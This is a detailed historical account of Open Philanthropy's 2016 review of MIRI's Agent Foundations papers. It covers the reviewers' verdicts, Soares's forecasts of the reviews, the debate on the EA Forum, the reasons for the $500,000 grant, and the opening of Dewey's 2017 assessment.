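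Those assumptions were the most serious weakness, and Open Philanthropy's adviser criticised them most clearly. If one forecaster is right about both short and long computations, a learner that finds it by testing short ones will also do well on long ones. The adviser thought this result was already obvious and that it left out the hard part, which is what to do when no forecaster can be trusted on long computations. The first external reviewer made the related point that the question arises because reasoners have too little computing power, yet the answer relied on an unlimited supply. The reviewer called this "intriguing if not self-defeating".

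The adviser still thought it worthwhile for somebody to study logical uncertainty, since systems that people understand in theory are likely to be safer. But they would rather assume that a machine's model of the world is wrong in some way and make the machine robust to the error, whereas MIRI seemed to be trying very hard to find the right model. They rated the paper in the same low range as the other adviser had rated *Inductive Coherence*. Soares said EvOp's success on the coin example made the result less trivial than the reviewers thought, but agreed it was not a large result.

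### Kosoy's draft and the overall judgement

Open Philanthropy described the reviews of Kosoy's draft, *Optimal Predictors*, as "very mixed." It did not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers disagreed about the mathematics or its relevance.

Open Philanthropy summarized the work as nontrivial but unimpressive, except for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. That summary fits the published reviews, which Soares had predicted would be mostly lukewarm. The advisers generally did not think solving the problems in the Agent Foundations agenda would be crucial. Some thought solutions would help but would be hard to find. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world profoundly, within 20 years.

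Open Philanthropy also asked the advisers how much the papers amounted to in total. It summarised their answer as roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. This was a poor result for four papers written by seven people, though the selection favoured newer staff and was never meant to represent all of MIRI's work. The estimate came from a conversation among the advisers, not from the professors, but it is roughly consistent with the professors' written estimates of somewhat under a year for the reflection paper and a month or two for the paper on delays. Neither external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* gave an estimate. The comparison with a graduate student doesn't reflect the fact that only about 20 people in the world could have written the reflection paper.

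The advisers thought the word "unsupervised" mattered, because a supervised student would have achieved substantially more in the same time. The reviews of the paper on delays support this view. The first external reviewer complained that the paper reinvented an existing framework for delayed feedback in its own unclear notation. A supervisor who worked in that field could have pointed the authors to the framework, and might also have caught the gaps in Lemma 7 before the paper went online. Soares admitted that the notation was more unusual than it needed to be, and explained that "we aren't natives to this subfield".

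## MIRI's forecasts of the reviews and the dispute over who could judge its work

Before Beckstead sent MIRI's papers to the reviewers, he asked MIRI to predict what they would think. He wrote that seeing the predictions first might help Open Philanthropy interpret the reviews. He suggested giving, for each paper, the probability that reviewers would find it "good", "bad", "meh" or incomprehensible. He also asked which results would mean something to a funder without MIRI's background knowledge, and said he would welcome a reply that the exercise was a waste of time. Soares gave probabilities for four papers, using only good, bad and meh, and cautioned that he had not thought too hard about them. He published these forecasts in September 2016 with his comments on the reviews.

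### The forecasts and how they did

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | External reviews, as coded by the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | meh, meh |
| Unbounded delays | 35% | 57% | 8% | bad, bad |
| Reflection in HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | good |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | unpublished |

Soares expected most reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* to find the mathematics correct but to wonder whether it was hard and what it was for. He was more pessimistic about the paper on delays. He thought reviewers would sense that it forced a problem into a field where it did not belong, and he said they would be right. He expected most reviewers not to understand the reflection paper, and a few to dismiss it as impossible because of Gödel's theorems.

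The reviewers did not use these labels, so scoring the forecasts requires assigning them. The table's coding and the arithmetic below are the author's, not MIRI's or Open Philanthropy's. Among the reviews that Open Philanthropy published, the two of *Inductive Coherence* count as meh, because one reviewer was "not extremely impressed" and the other disliked the results but was enthusiastic about the general area. Both reviews of the paper on delays count as bad, because one reviewer could not confirm the main result and the other thought the paper added "very little to what is already known". The review of the reflection paper counts as good, because the reviewer called the results "an important milestone" and wanted the authors to continue.

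Soares gave this set of verdicts a probability of 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.10, or 0.0044. Guessing, with one chance in three for each verdict, would give (1/3)^5, or 0.0041, so his forecasts did about 7 per cent better. He did better than guessing on *Inductive Coherence*, where he gave the right verdict a 60 per cent chance, and about as well as guessing on the paper on delays. His forecast for the reflection paper, which he gave only a 10 per cent chance of a good review, offset nearly all of his advantage.

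The result depends heavily on how the reviews are coded. If the review of the reflection paper were coded as "meh", the probability would rise to 0.029, seven times the guesser's. If one review of *Inductive Coherence* were coded as "bad", it would fall to 0.0015, about a third of the guesser's. The calculation also treats two reviews of the same paper as independent, which they probably are not. Five verdicts are too few to show whether Soares could predict reviewers.

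Soares's individual wrong forecasts are more informative. He expected specialists to misunderstand the reflection paper, but the one specialist Open Philanthropy found for it understood it well. Soares had feared that reviewers would dismiss the paper because of Gödel's theorems, but this reviewer explained that the theorems do not rule out a sound system that checks proofs in a slightly different logic. The paper belonged to an established field, the study of proof assistants, and the reviewer, a specialist in that field, was able to judge it and liked it.

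Soares also wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws, though he thought some might believe they had found one, most likely in the reflection paper. He also said he would be surprised if anyone called the result on delays incorrect. The first reviewer of the delays paper then reported several gaps in the proof of its main theorem. The second was not convinced that all the arguments were rigorous and pointed out an ambiguous definition. Neither reviewer showed that the theorem was false, and the authors later revised the proof. But outside specialists can judge whether a proof is complete without sharing MIRI's views on AI, and here they had noticed problems that MIRI had missed.

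Other predictions held up better. Soares expected people to complain that the paper on delays ignored the usual simplifications in its field, and an external reviewer and an adviser both did. He also expected most reviewers of *Optimal Predictors* to find it hard to follow, and those who understood it to find it promising. The "very mixed" reviews that Open Philanthropy reported are at least consistent with that.

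He also forecast the technical advisers' views separately. He expected them to respect the reflection paper as progress on MIRI's own agenda, and put the chance of "good" at 50 per cent. But he expected them to doubt that such work would reduce AI risk, and put the chance of "bad" at 55 per cent. The two published reviews fit this pattern.

### Why MIRI expected little praise

Yudkowsky had argued before the reviews that reviewers would look for the wrong thing. In an email that MIRI had partly shared with Open Philanthropy and that Soares later excerpted, he said that progress in AI safety at this stage mainly consists of understanding the problems more clearly. His example was the joke that holding a powerful machine's off switch might be dangerous. A researcher has made progress once they see the joke as an open technical problem of how to design a machine that has no reason either to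 prevent its operators from switching it off or to make them do it. MIRI calls one approach to this "utility indifference".

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, first proposed utility indifference. Yudkowsky said that he and Fallenstein had found it failed completely, but he still considered it a large step beyond the joke. A student who knew about the proposal and its failure would at least think about the problem before building a machine. The next steps would be to solve the problem for an idealised machine with unlimited computing power and, much later, for real machines.

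He expected the solutions that finally worked to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long. A reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for five years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He compared this with Judea Pearl's work on causal models, where the basic idea is simple but many of the proofs are complicated. If a MIRI solution looked difficult, he took that as a sign that the researchers were still confused and grasping at complicated results to understand the problem slightly better.

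This argument fits some of the complaints that followed. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the results on delays in a day or two, which is the sort of remark Yudkowsky had predicted. Ideas often look obvious afterwards, and the time someone needs to prove a theorem after reading it is weak evidence of how hard it was to think of the question.

But an idea can also look obvious because it is obvious. Pearl's basic idea earned its reputation because other researchers adopted it and solved problems with it, and a funder in 2016 had no comparable evidence about *Inductive Coherence*. Yudkowsky's argument also fits poorly with the reception of the reflection paper. It was the hardest of the published papers to produce, which counted slightly against it by his standard, but reviewers liked it best.

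Soares made a different case. He thought a research nonprofit was useful partly because MIRI's questions were "an awkward fit for academia", and he compared MIRI's best results to low-hanging fruit on strange branches. For example, Löb's theorem, which game theorists do not usually use, had helped the MIRI researcher Andrew Critch show how two different programs can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without either being open to exploitation.

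He thought the choice of questions to pursue depended on mathematical intuitions that were very hard to pass on to others. This was one reason MIRI and Open Philanthropy had needed such long conversations. He hoped outsiders would be able to judge the intuitions more objectively as MIRI built up a record of solving its problems or failing to.

His main example was the pair of papers on logical uncertainty, which interested MIRI because their methods conflicted. He had forecast a 70 per cent chance that Christiano would see the two papers together as real progress.

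The reviews partly support this. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* did not expect it to help with safety, but said that the difficulty of reconciling the two methods was "perhaps more interesting" and might lead to something more exciting. However, the external reviewers of the paper on delays had some context for it, because their review form linked to a MIRI blog post that introduced both papers. The first reviewer quoted claims from the post and concluded that MIRI's description "sounds impressive" but might not correctly describe what the theorem showed.

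### Predicting the same reviews either way

Open Philanthropy also recorded MIRI's forecast that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be so "whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress". If that is right, unfavourable reviews are very weak evidence against MIRI.

Soares's own forecast implied that an unimpressed review would be weak evidence against MIRI's work. He thought the work on delays was real progress, yet put the chance of an unimpressed external reviewer at 92 per cent. Suppose the chance would be 97 per cent if the work were worthless. Someone who thinks the two possibilities equally likely should lower the probability of real progress only from 50 to 49 per cent after an unimpressed review, but raise it to 73 per cent after a good one. A group that reasons this way would therefore gain much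 more confidence from a good review than it would lose from a bad one. The 97 per cent is only illustrative, but an unimpressed review would be weak evidence at any figure close to 92.

Sceptics objected that a theory that predicts unimpressed experts in either case is shielded from the evidence experts usually provide. Many researchers whose work is poor also believe that the experts have failed to understand it. In autumn 2016 one sceptic argued on the EA Forum that MIRI could hardly have hoped for a more sympathetic hearing. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, Dewey had spent about 100 hours on its agenda, and Open Philanthropy had paid specialists to read the papers. The sceptic thought it more likely that the research was weak or misdirected than that all these people had failed to understand it.

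Soares replied that he had been surprised by how far apart he and Dewey were, and he blamed himself for much of it. Early on, Dewey had asked what would go wrong with an advanced AI if its programmers did not understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer directly when he should have explained that MIRI did not choose its problems by imagining particular failures. Midway through the process, Dewey wrote down what he had understood, a check Soares had assumed was unnecessary, and Soares discovered that many of his ideas had come across as something quite different.

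His account makes misunderstanding a more plausible explanation than the sceptic allowed. But if a sympathetic researcher with relevant experience could misunderstand the agenda after 100 hours, a professor reading a single paper had little chance of understanding it. MIRI also did little to help such readers. Soares himself believed that the reflection paper left out its motivation in AI entirely, and the adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* found no explanation of its connection to safety in the paper or the accompanying blog post.

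MIRI's position left some room for contrary evidence. Soares said he would be very surprised if an adviser claimed to understand exactly why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, understood the result in *Inductive Coherence*, and still thought it had no bearing on the question. No adviser made this claim in the published reviews. The adviser who reviewed that paper wrote that they had quite possibly misjudged it, and the adviser who reviewed the paper on delays had to speculate about MIRI's reasons. Soares partly agreed with those guesses but said that some missed his main reason. Open Philanthropy reported that Christiano, who had thought about the subject for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

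### Which papers the reviewers saw

Some of the dispute was about whether the reviewers had read the right papers. Soares thought the result that would impress them most was a solution to the "grain of truth" problem in game theory. Players can learn to predict each other if each starts with a list of possible strategies that includes the one its opponent is using. This is hard to arrange when the players are very general reasoners, because each must consider opponents who are themselves reasoning about it. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a large class of players for which the condition holds, and the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a recognised venue, accepted their paper.

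Soares put the chance of a good external review for this paper at 40 per cent or more, compared with 8 to 25 per cent for the others. MIRI submitted it, but Open Philanthropy left it out of the review because it did not meet other criteria. Open Philanthropy had asked for results that favoured newer staff, and it wanted to avoid older collaborations with Christiano. He did not write this paper, but its method relied on an earlier one he wrote with Fallenstein and Taylor.

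The sceptic on the Forum thought MIRI had made a surprising mistake in not submitting the work academics would rate most highly, since doubts about its technical quality were well known. Soares said that if he had been choosing for technical impressiveness, he might have replaced the two papers on logical uncertainty with the grain of truth paper and Critch's work on cooperation. But MIRI had originally offered its most important results, including the conflict between the two methods for handling logical uncertainty. No single paper contained that result, so Open Philanthropy reviewed the two papers separately.

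He also thought the two sides had misunderstood each other about the forecasts. He had meant that the papers were poor evidence of what MIRI could do. He believed Open Philanthropy had taken him to mean only that the external reviews would be poor evidence, and so had given the advisers' reviews considerable weight.

Open Philanthropy had good reasons for these preferences, but reviewing papers chosen this way cannot measure a whole research programme. It still concluded from the review process that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on its agenda, a broader claim than the selected papers alone could support. The stronger papers might have changed that judgement, but they would have done less to answer the advisers' doubts about the agenda's relevance.

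### The argument on the EA Forum

At the end of November, Cotton-Barratt (2016) explained in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* that he was giving to MIRI for the first time, although he shared some of the doubts about it and did not fully endorse its work. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who knew some MIRI staff personally, called the comparison with an unsupervised graduate student "bemusingly unfair". He knew doctoral students in mathematics at Oxford and found it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of the most talented of them, but he thought the wording suggested something much lower.

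He gave two reasons. First, he thought much of MIRI's contribution was stating problems precisely enough for mathematicians to work on them, after which some of the solutions were easy, and he suspected the reviewers had concentrated on the solutions. Second, he thought it much easier to progress quickly when filling in the details of an established field than when laying the foundations of a new one, so the remark about supervision seemed confused to him. He accepted that a supervisor might have improved MIRI's writing.

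Steinhardt, one of the four technical advisers, answered in the comments by quoting external reviewers who had asked whether MIRI's definitions were the right ones for its problem. These reviewers were judging the theory as well as the difficulty of the proofs. He added that nobody can assess a definition separately from what one can prove with it.

Cotton-Barratt conceded that he had not "quite done [his] homework" and that the reviews had been significantly concerned with building theory. His remaining disagreement with Open Philanthropy was about how to treat an unclear case. MIRI might be developing a useful theory and explaining it badly, or it might not have one at all. He gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, but he understood Open Philanthropy to think that if MIRI could not explain the value of the work, there might not be much.

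Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member who had worked there from 2008 to 2012, thought outsiders should expect this difficulty. She used Thomas Kuhn's idea, from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, of a "preparadigm" field, whose researchers do not yet agree on its foundations. In her account, research begins as a vague idea in one person's mind, becomes something a few colleagues can follow, then something many in the field find interesting without agreeing on its value, and finally work everyone in the field recognises as valuable. She thought that no work on AI safety had reached the last stage, and that moving an idea forward could take years even when it was good.

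She concluded that researchers in such a field should have secure funding and freedom to choose their approach, because funders' judgements are unreliable and most of the value comes from a few unusual successes. This is a good reason to support several approaches, but it offers little help to a funder with limited money, who still has to choose among them. A mistaken programme at an early stage can look exactly like a promising one, and Salamon herself noted that many ideas turn out to be mirages.

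Cotton-Barratt and Salamon agreed that researchers should put effort into explaining the work they have already chosen to do. Cotton-Barratt suspected that MIRI did too little of this. In his experience, trying to explain an idea clearly improves the research, because it often shows researchers that they understand the idea less well than they thought. Another commenter, who had attended a MIRI workshop on decision theory, could describe one of its ideas at a party but got lost when trying to write it down.

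Cotton-Barratt also gave some slight evidence that MIRI could be right about an idea before it could explain why. Its researchers had repeatedly failed to convince him of something, then succeeded more than a year later. He had once thought decision theory largely irrelevant to AI safety but now saw ways it could matter. He still counted a failure to explain an idea as some evidence against it, because natural and correct ideas tend to be easier to explain.

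Muehlhauser, who by then worked at Open Philanthropy but had taken no part in its decision on MIRI, wrote that he had also donated, for very similar reasons, and had reacted to the write-up in much the same way. Neither he, as a former director of MIRI, nor Salamon was a neutral judge. Most of the people who knew the work well enough to defend it had some connection with MIRI.

The sceptic had meanwhile bet Carl Shulman, another Forum member, $1,000 at even odds on whether Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would be more favourable. The loser would pay the winner's chosen charity. Shulman won and chose MIRI.

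## The $500,000 grant of 2016 and the reasons given for it

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI despite the reviews, and Good Ventures paid it. According to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2016), it made the grant in August 2016 for general support, so MIRI could spend the money as it saw fit. Open Philanthropy published a long explanation because it had found MIRI hard to assess and expected other donors to want a frank view. The judgements mainly came from Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky. Colleagues wrote the text, the investigators checked it, and MIRI's staff read it before publication.

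### The options

MIRI was spending about $2 million a year and had between $2.4 million and $2.6 million in reserve, a little over a year's costs. Soares said that with an annual budget of $3 million to $4 million and two years of reserves, he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. That budget would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. MIRI would put anything beyond that into prizes for solving open problems in AI safety, ideally totaling $5 million.

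The largest grant Open Philanthropy considered was $1.5 million a year, probably for two years. It would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy rejected this option mainly because it had strong reservations about the Agent Foundations agenda. It thought that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. It held the second view tentatively, since some of its advisers thought that versions of the research could be very valuable if MIRI pursued them well.

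The rejection of the larger grant follows fairly directly from the review, because that grant would mostly have paid for new researchers and the review had concentrated on the work of MIRI's newer staff. But the review did not determine the size of the grant. Open Philanthropy thought one could make a case for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it chose $500,000.

### Reasons that depended on the research

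Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because it might have misjudged the research, since few people were clearly qualified to assess it. Christiano's relative optimism added to this doubt, because he might have understood the problem better than the other advisers. Another reason was that traditional funders were less likely to support MIRI than most other research Open Philanthropy might fund.

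Doubt about the assessment could count for or against the grant, because the research might also have been worse than Open Philanthropy thought. The argument works only because one mistake could be much worse than the other. If the research was worthless, the funder would lose $500,000, but if it was important and MIRI could not expand, the loss might be much greater. Any group whose work nobody can judge could make the same argument. Open Philanthropy limited its use of the argument by saying that it would probably stop renewing its support after two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research.

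Open Philanthropy also thought the research might improve. MIRI had done full-time technical research only since 2013, and most of its researchers were fairly recent hires. In May 2016 it announced that it would spend a significant fraction of its time on a second agenda, on how to build safe systems descended from present-day machine learning. The advisers had not reviewed this agenda thoroughly because MIRI had done very little work on it.

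This was a weak reason, and Open Philanthropy listed nearly the same facts among its reservations. Jessica Taylor was the only member of MIRI's staff with much hands-on experience of machine learning, which plenty of researchers elsewhere already had. MIRI might therefore have less to offer in machine learning than in the unusual mathematics it had chosen. The unpublished work on logical induction was a better reason for hope. MIRI considered it more impressive than its older papers, but Open Philanthropy wanted to see it written up first. The work later became the basis for the much larger grant of 2017.

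The argument about the supply of researchers depended only partly on the quality of MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy expected MIRI to bring more thoughtful technical people into AI safety, generally without taking them from places where they would do more good, such as the leading AI laboratories. It also valued MIRI's unusual outlook. MIRI thought catastrophic accidents were much more likely than other safety researchers did, and doubted that anyone would easily find general safety measures. Open Philanthropy thought the field would benefit if some people concentrated on how the standard approaches could go wrong.

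Poor reviews do not refute this reason for the grant, because a pessimist can be useful to a field without proving important theorems. But the reviewed papers were about logic and prediction, and none examined how standard approaches fail. Extra researchers also help only if they eventually do something useful. Open Philanthropy's intuition was that safety research works best close to the most advanced AI systems, and MIRI's researchers were far from these.

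### Reasons that did not

Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with publicising and sharpening the value alignment problem, a reason for the grant that had little to do with the quality of MIRI's recent papers. It knew of MIRI writing about the problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others gave it much attention. The technical advisers and the people deciding on the grant generally agreed that MIRI should receive some support for this work.

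Paying for past work is reasonable, as prizes do, and encourages others to take up neglected problems, but it does not show that the recipient will use the next $500,000 well. Open Philanthropy tried to address this by arguing that MIRI had done good in ways that would have been hard to predict, and might do so again. MIRI had inspired or helped other researchers, and had given substantial early support to two Open Philanthropy grantees, the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically talented school students. This is evidence about MIRI as an organisation, but much of it dates from the period before MIRI turned to mathematics, when it spent far more of its time on writing and recruiting.

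Open Philanthropy also considered MIRI's values particularly close to its own, especially MIRI's commitment to effective altruism. Shared values matter more for a general support grant than for a project grant, because the funder gives up control over the spending. But they are not evidence of competence, and they make a funder more likely to be lenient.

MIRI was also "shovel-ready", meaning that it already worked on the right subject and could use more money at once. In 2011 it had no plans for extra money, but by 2016 it had a budget and a hiring plan. This resolved the earlier question of whether MIRI had room for more funding, but it did not show that the research was worth funding.

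Finally, MIRI's senior staff had spent much time on the review, and Open Philanthropy thought they deserved something like the "participation grants" that GiveWell gives to charities it evaluates. According to GiveWell (2017), a charity received $100,000 for completing the first phase of its review and agreeing to publication, whether or not GiveWell recommended it. That phase usually involved one or two phone calls of an hour or two, commenting on the notes, and sharing some internal documents. Good Ventures' *GiveWell — Top Charity “Participation” Grants* (2016) gives the same rate for September 2016, a month after the MIRI award. The foundation provided $500,000 that month for such payments in the following year.

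Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI had spent several times as much effort as these charities usually do. If "several" means three to five, paying in proportion would have meant $300,000 to $500,000, which is most or all of the grant. Open Philanthropy evidently did not intend to pay in proportion, since it wrote that this reason would not justify the full amount. MIRI had also spent some of the time on the misunderstandings between Soares and Dewey. The payment was fair compensation, and it let a group submit to a critical review without being worse off. Open Philanthropy also expected to ask MIRI's staff for substantially more of their time as it expanded its work on AI risk.

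In the suggestions for individual donors that Open Philanthropy staff published later in 2016, Dewey ranked the reasons by the weight he gave them: MIRI's readiness to use the money, its unusual outlook, doubt about the assessment, the unpredictable benefits of the past, and the possibility of better research. The first two did not require MIRI's agenda to be right. He also wrote that he knew of no other organisation so fully focused on global catastrophic risks from AI. He thought MIRI was unusually good at concentrating on whatever it believed would be most effective, though he disagreed with its judgement about what that was.

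### The reservations

Open Philanthropy's main reservation was that, after "a great deal of effort" to understand the case for MIRI's technical research, it remained unconvinced that this research, MIRI's core work, was valuable. It also had reservations about MIRI's limited engagement with mainstream academia.

Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI often communicated in idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways. It thought this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the value alignment problem, and had made some reluctant to work on AI risk for fear of being associated with MIRI. It also mentioned, without describing them, instances of unprofessional behaviour by MIRI's staff that had created similar risks, and it thought there could be more harm of this kind.

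These complaints weaken MIRI's credit for its early work on value alignment, because MIRI seems to have both publicised the problem and put people off it. They also mean that a grant could do harm, rather than just waste money, if MIRI discouraged able researchers from entering a very small field. MIRI's reputation may also help to explain the fear of looking foolish that Karnofsky had heard about among AI researchers. Open Philanthropy evidently thought the benefits outweighed the harm, but it did not try to estimate the size of the harm, so an outsider cannot check the comparison.

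### The sum as a signal

The arguments fitted a wide range of figures, so Open Philanthropy chose the one it felt would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It thought $500,000 a year would show that it saw substantial value in MIRI, but not enough to want to meet all of MIRI's needs. It expected to give similar amounts to good academic researchers in the field, though not to the very best. It warned that this did not mean MIRI's research was as good as theirs, because a good part of MIRI's value came from its other contributions.

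That warning shows why the size of a grant is a weak signal. The same $500,000 could reflect good research, or mediocre research by a group that had done other useful things, and readers could tell which only from the explanation. Dewey called the size "fairly arbitrary". Beckstead, who led the investigation, wrote in the same staff suggestions that colleagues were debating how cautious to be with grants to organisations like MIRI, and that he tended to favour larger grants than the other decision-makers did.

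Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance that it would renew the grant the next year, partly because recurring support would help MIRI plan and partly because its own main doubts would take longer to resolve. After two years it would probably reassess MIRI in more depth. To continue funding after that, it would probably need a stronger and more easily evaluated case that the existing research was relevant, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit. The last condition, taken literally, would have let MIRI keep its funding without persuading anyone about its mathematics. But elsewhere in the same explanation, Open Philanthropy said it was unlikely to keep renewing the grant without a stronger case that the research was valuable.

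### Where the funder followed its referees

Open Philanthropy largely followed its referees in deciding how much to give, as distinct from whether to give at all. Their reviews were mostly lukewarm, and it declined to fund MIRI's expansion.

The external reviewers assessed MIRI's papers, but Open Philanthropy had not asked them whether MIRI deserved a grant, so its decision to give one did not overrule them. Its advisers generally favoured some support, but they agreed on it as recognition for MIRI's early writing on value alignment, and Open Philanthropy did not report what amount they had in mind. Open Philanthropy chose the $500,000 figure itself. Someone who believed that MIRI deserved a reward for what it wrote in 2001 could still think that $100,000 would have been enough.

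### Hits-based giving

In April 2016, four months before the award, Karnofsky had published a general defence of funding things that experts doubt. *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016) compared philanthropy with venture capital, where a few enormous successes pay for many failures. He considered two $1 million grants equally good if one was certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other had a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing, because both would prevent 500 deaths on average. Open Philanthropy was willing to support work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail if the possible success was large enough.

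Karnofsky gave historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation funded agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick, a philanthropist and feminist, was by one account the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky acknowledged that people might remember the successes and forget the failures, but he thought all these donors would have been on a fairly short list of the most prominent philanthropists in their fields before they made their gifts.

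Karnofsky used these cases to argue against several rules that suit most decisions, including GiveWell's. He thought a funder looking for hits should not require strong evidence, because good evidence usually exists only where others have already spent a lot of money. It should find out what experts think but not defer to them, because neglected ideas are often rejected by experts. He would still take it as a bad sign if no experts agreed with Open Philanthropy, but when experts disagreed, he was willing to side with some of them. He counted anyone with long experience of an issue as an expert.

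The MIRI grant fits Karnofsky's advice only in part. The experts did not all agree, since Christiano was relatively optimistic, and general support matches Karnofsky's call to back strong leaders with few conditions. But Karnofsky's ideal grant begins with a trusted staff member who knows a cause deeply and is very excited about somebody whose work few others appreciate. Dewey had put in the time but was unconvinced by the research. Karnofsky had also warned that compromises among many people produce defensible decisions more often than outstanding ones, and $500,000 looks like a compromise. A funder who saw MIRI as a likely hit would have paid for its expansion.

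The main objection to the essay is that a funder in a closed circle of friends would behave the same way, backing unpopular ideas on thin evidence, finding the critics unpersuasive and feeling well informed. Karnofsky acknowledged the risk. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would often look overconfident and underinformed, and would run a real risk of being so. He lived with people who shared his interest in effective altruism, and said that asking his friends to stand aside would deprive him of some of the advice he valued most. He thought a funder that refused every grant its friends favoured and outsiders ignored would miss some of its best opportunities.

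His safeguards were to tell decision-makers about personal connections, seek out opposing views, have key staff learn the issues themselves, question how relationships might be distorting their judgement, and consult colleagues without such ties. Open Philanthropy made a serious attempt at several of these in its 2016 review. It paid strangers to criticise MIRI, included two of MIRI's old critics among its advisers, and published most of what they wrote. It also publicly disclosed some of the friendships. In August 2017 it stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it worked with, which removed one of the few ways outsiders could check whether such ties were affecting its judgement.

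Another way to check would be to count how often this kind of giving succeeds. In December 2016, Peter Wildeford raised that question on the EA Forum in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry out a study he had designed to answer it. Karnofsky's examples show that large successes happen, but not how many failures a funder should expect for each one. Without that number, nobody can say whether the successes make up for the failures.

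### How MIRI and its donors took the news

In September MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date and its second-largest single contribution of any kind. Soares, who wrote the announcement, said the grant was not "a full endorsement". He linked to the reviews, which he called "generally negative", and said he found the criticisms reasonable, in that he either agreed with them or thought the disagreement would take a longer conversation to settle. He still thought the two papers on logical uncertainty had been important steps. If the reviewers could not see this, he thought, either MIRI had explained the work badly or its importance was hard to judge from the papers alone.

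He hoped that the grant, together with a $300,000 donation from Blake Borgeson and continued support from other donors, would let MIRI double its research team again. The team did not double in 2016. According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), it grew from three people to six in 2015, and then growth slowed.

Some donors on the EA Forum took the explanation as bad news. In a comment on MIRI's fundraising appeal that autumn, the sceptic who had bet against Shulman pointed out that the stated reasons for the grant were mostly independent of the research. He mentioned the payment for taking part in the review, MIRI's help in starting SPARC, and the hedge against uncertainty, and called the result "hardly a ringing endorsement". He also noted that Open Philanthropy had ranked MIRI's research below that of its better academic grantees, and compared the grant with about $1.1 million for the Future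 of Life Institute and $5.5 million for a new centre at Berkeley.

His reading of the reasons was accurate, except that hedging against uncertainty does concern the research, since it matters only if the research might be good. His comparison of the amounts was less fair, because the Future of Life Institute's grant paid for projects by several teams and the Berkeley grant was for setting up a centre. He agreed with MIRI's defenders that the comparison with an unsupervised graduate student was harsh.

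Dewey did not want donors to treat the grant as "decisive evidence" in MIRI's favour. He thought the uncertainty made it more important than usual for individuals to judge for themselves, but he still recommended MIRI as a reasonably strong choice. Beckstead ranked MIRI first for donations on AI risk, ahead of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he had once worked, because he saw a larger funding gap at MIRI.

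Other donors were giving less. With four days of the fundraiser left, Soares reported that it had raised about $384,000, compared with $955,000 from MIRI's two fundraisers in 2015. He worried that people expected Open Philanthropy to take care of MIRI, or thought that it wanted them to give less. The sceptic suspected that a mixed review from a respected funder had made them less enthusiastic. MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) gave as the likelier explanation that more people than usual were waiting until the end of the year to donate. The fundraiser had raised $589,316, about $160,000 short of its target, and late donations had made up the difference by 22 December.

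The late donations support MIRI's explanation, but MIRI's revenue still fell short of what Open Philanthropy had expected. According to Soares, Open Philanthropy had expected its $500,000 grant to raise MIRI's 2016 revenue from $1.6–2 million to $2.1–2.5 million. On 11 November the total was $1.73 million including the grant, and another $160,000 would bring it to about $1.9 million.

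## The $3.75 million grant of 2017 and the single favourable reviewer

In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it hoped to write more about MIRI's research. Dewey did so in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, an essay he had posted on the EA Forum by early July 2017. It covers only the theoretical research in the Agent Foundations agenda. Colleagues, technical advisers and MIRI's staff had commented on a draft, and some disagreed with him and with each other. Dewey published the essay without a long revision and warned that parts were very likely mistaken, though he did not know which. Three months later, Open Philanthropy raised MIRI's yearly funding to two and a half times the previous amount.

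### Dewey's case for and against the agenda

Dewey understood the agenda as an attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. The parts were meant to fit together eventually into a full description of a machine that pursues a goal in the real world, regardless of how fast it runs, something like a repaired version of AIXI.

Dewey and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed argument for this work. The results did not capture MIRI's views well, and he and his colleagues did not find them persuasive, so he used a simpler argument. He argued that advanced AI will have an enormous effect, and that people may be unable to intervene once some systems are capable enough. Designers who have no satisfying account of how a machine should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to end in catastrophe, so they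 should understand what they are doing before they build the machine. The argument does not depend on predicting any particular failure. Dewey compared the agenda to basic science, where people such as Faraday and Turing found important truths because existing explanations did not satisfy them.

Dewey accepted much of this. He agreed that AIXI was inadequate, that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they could not describe what it was doing. But he doubted that MIRI's research would provide such a description.

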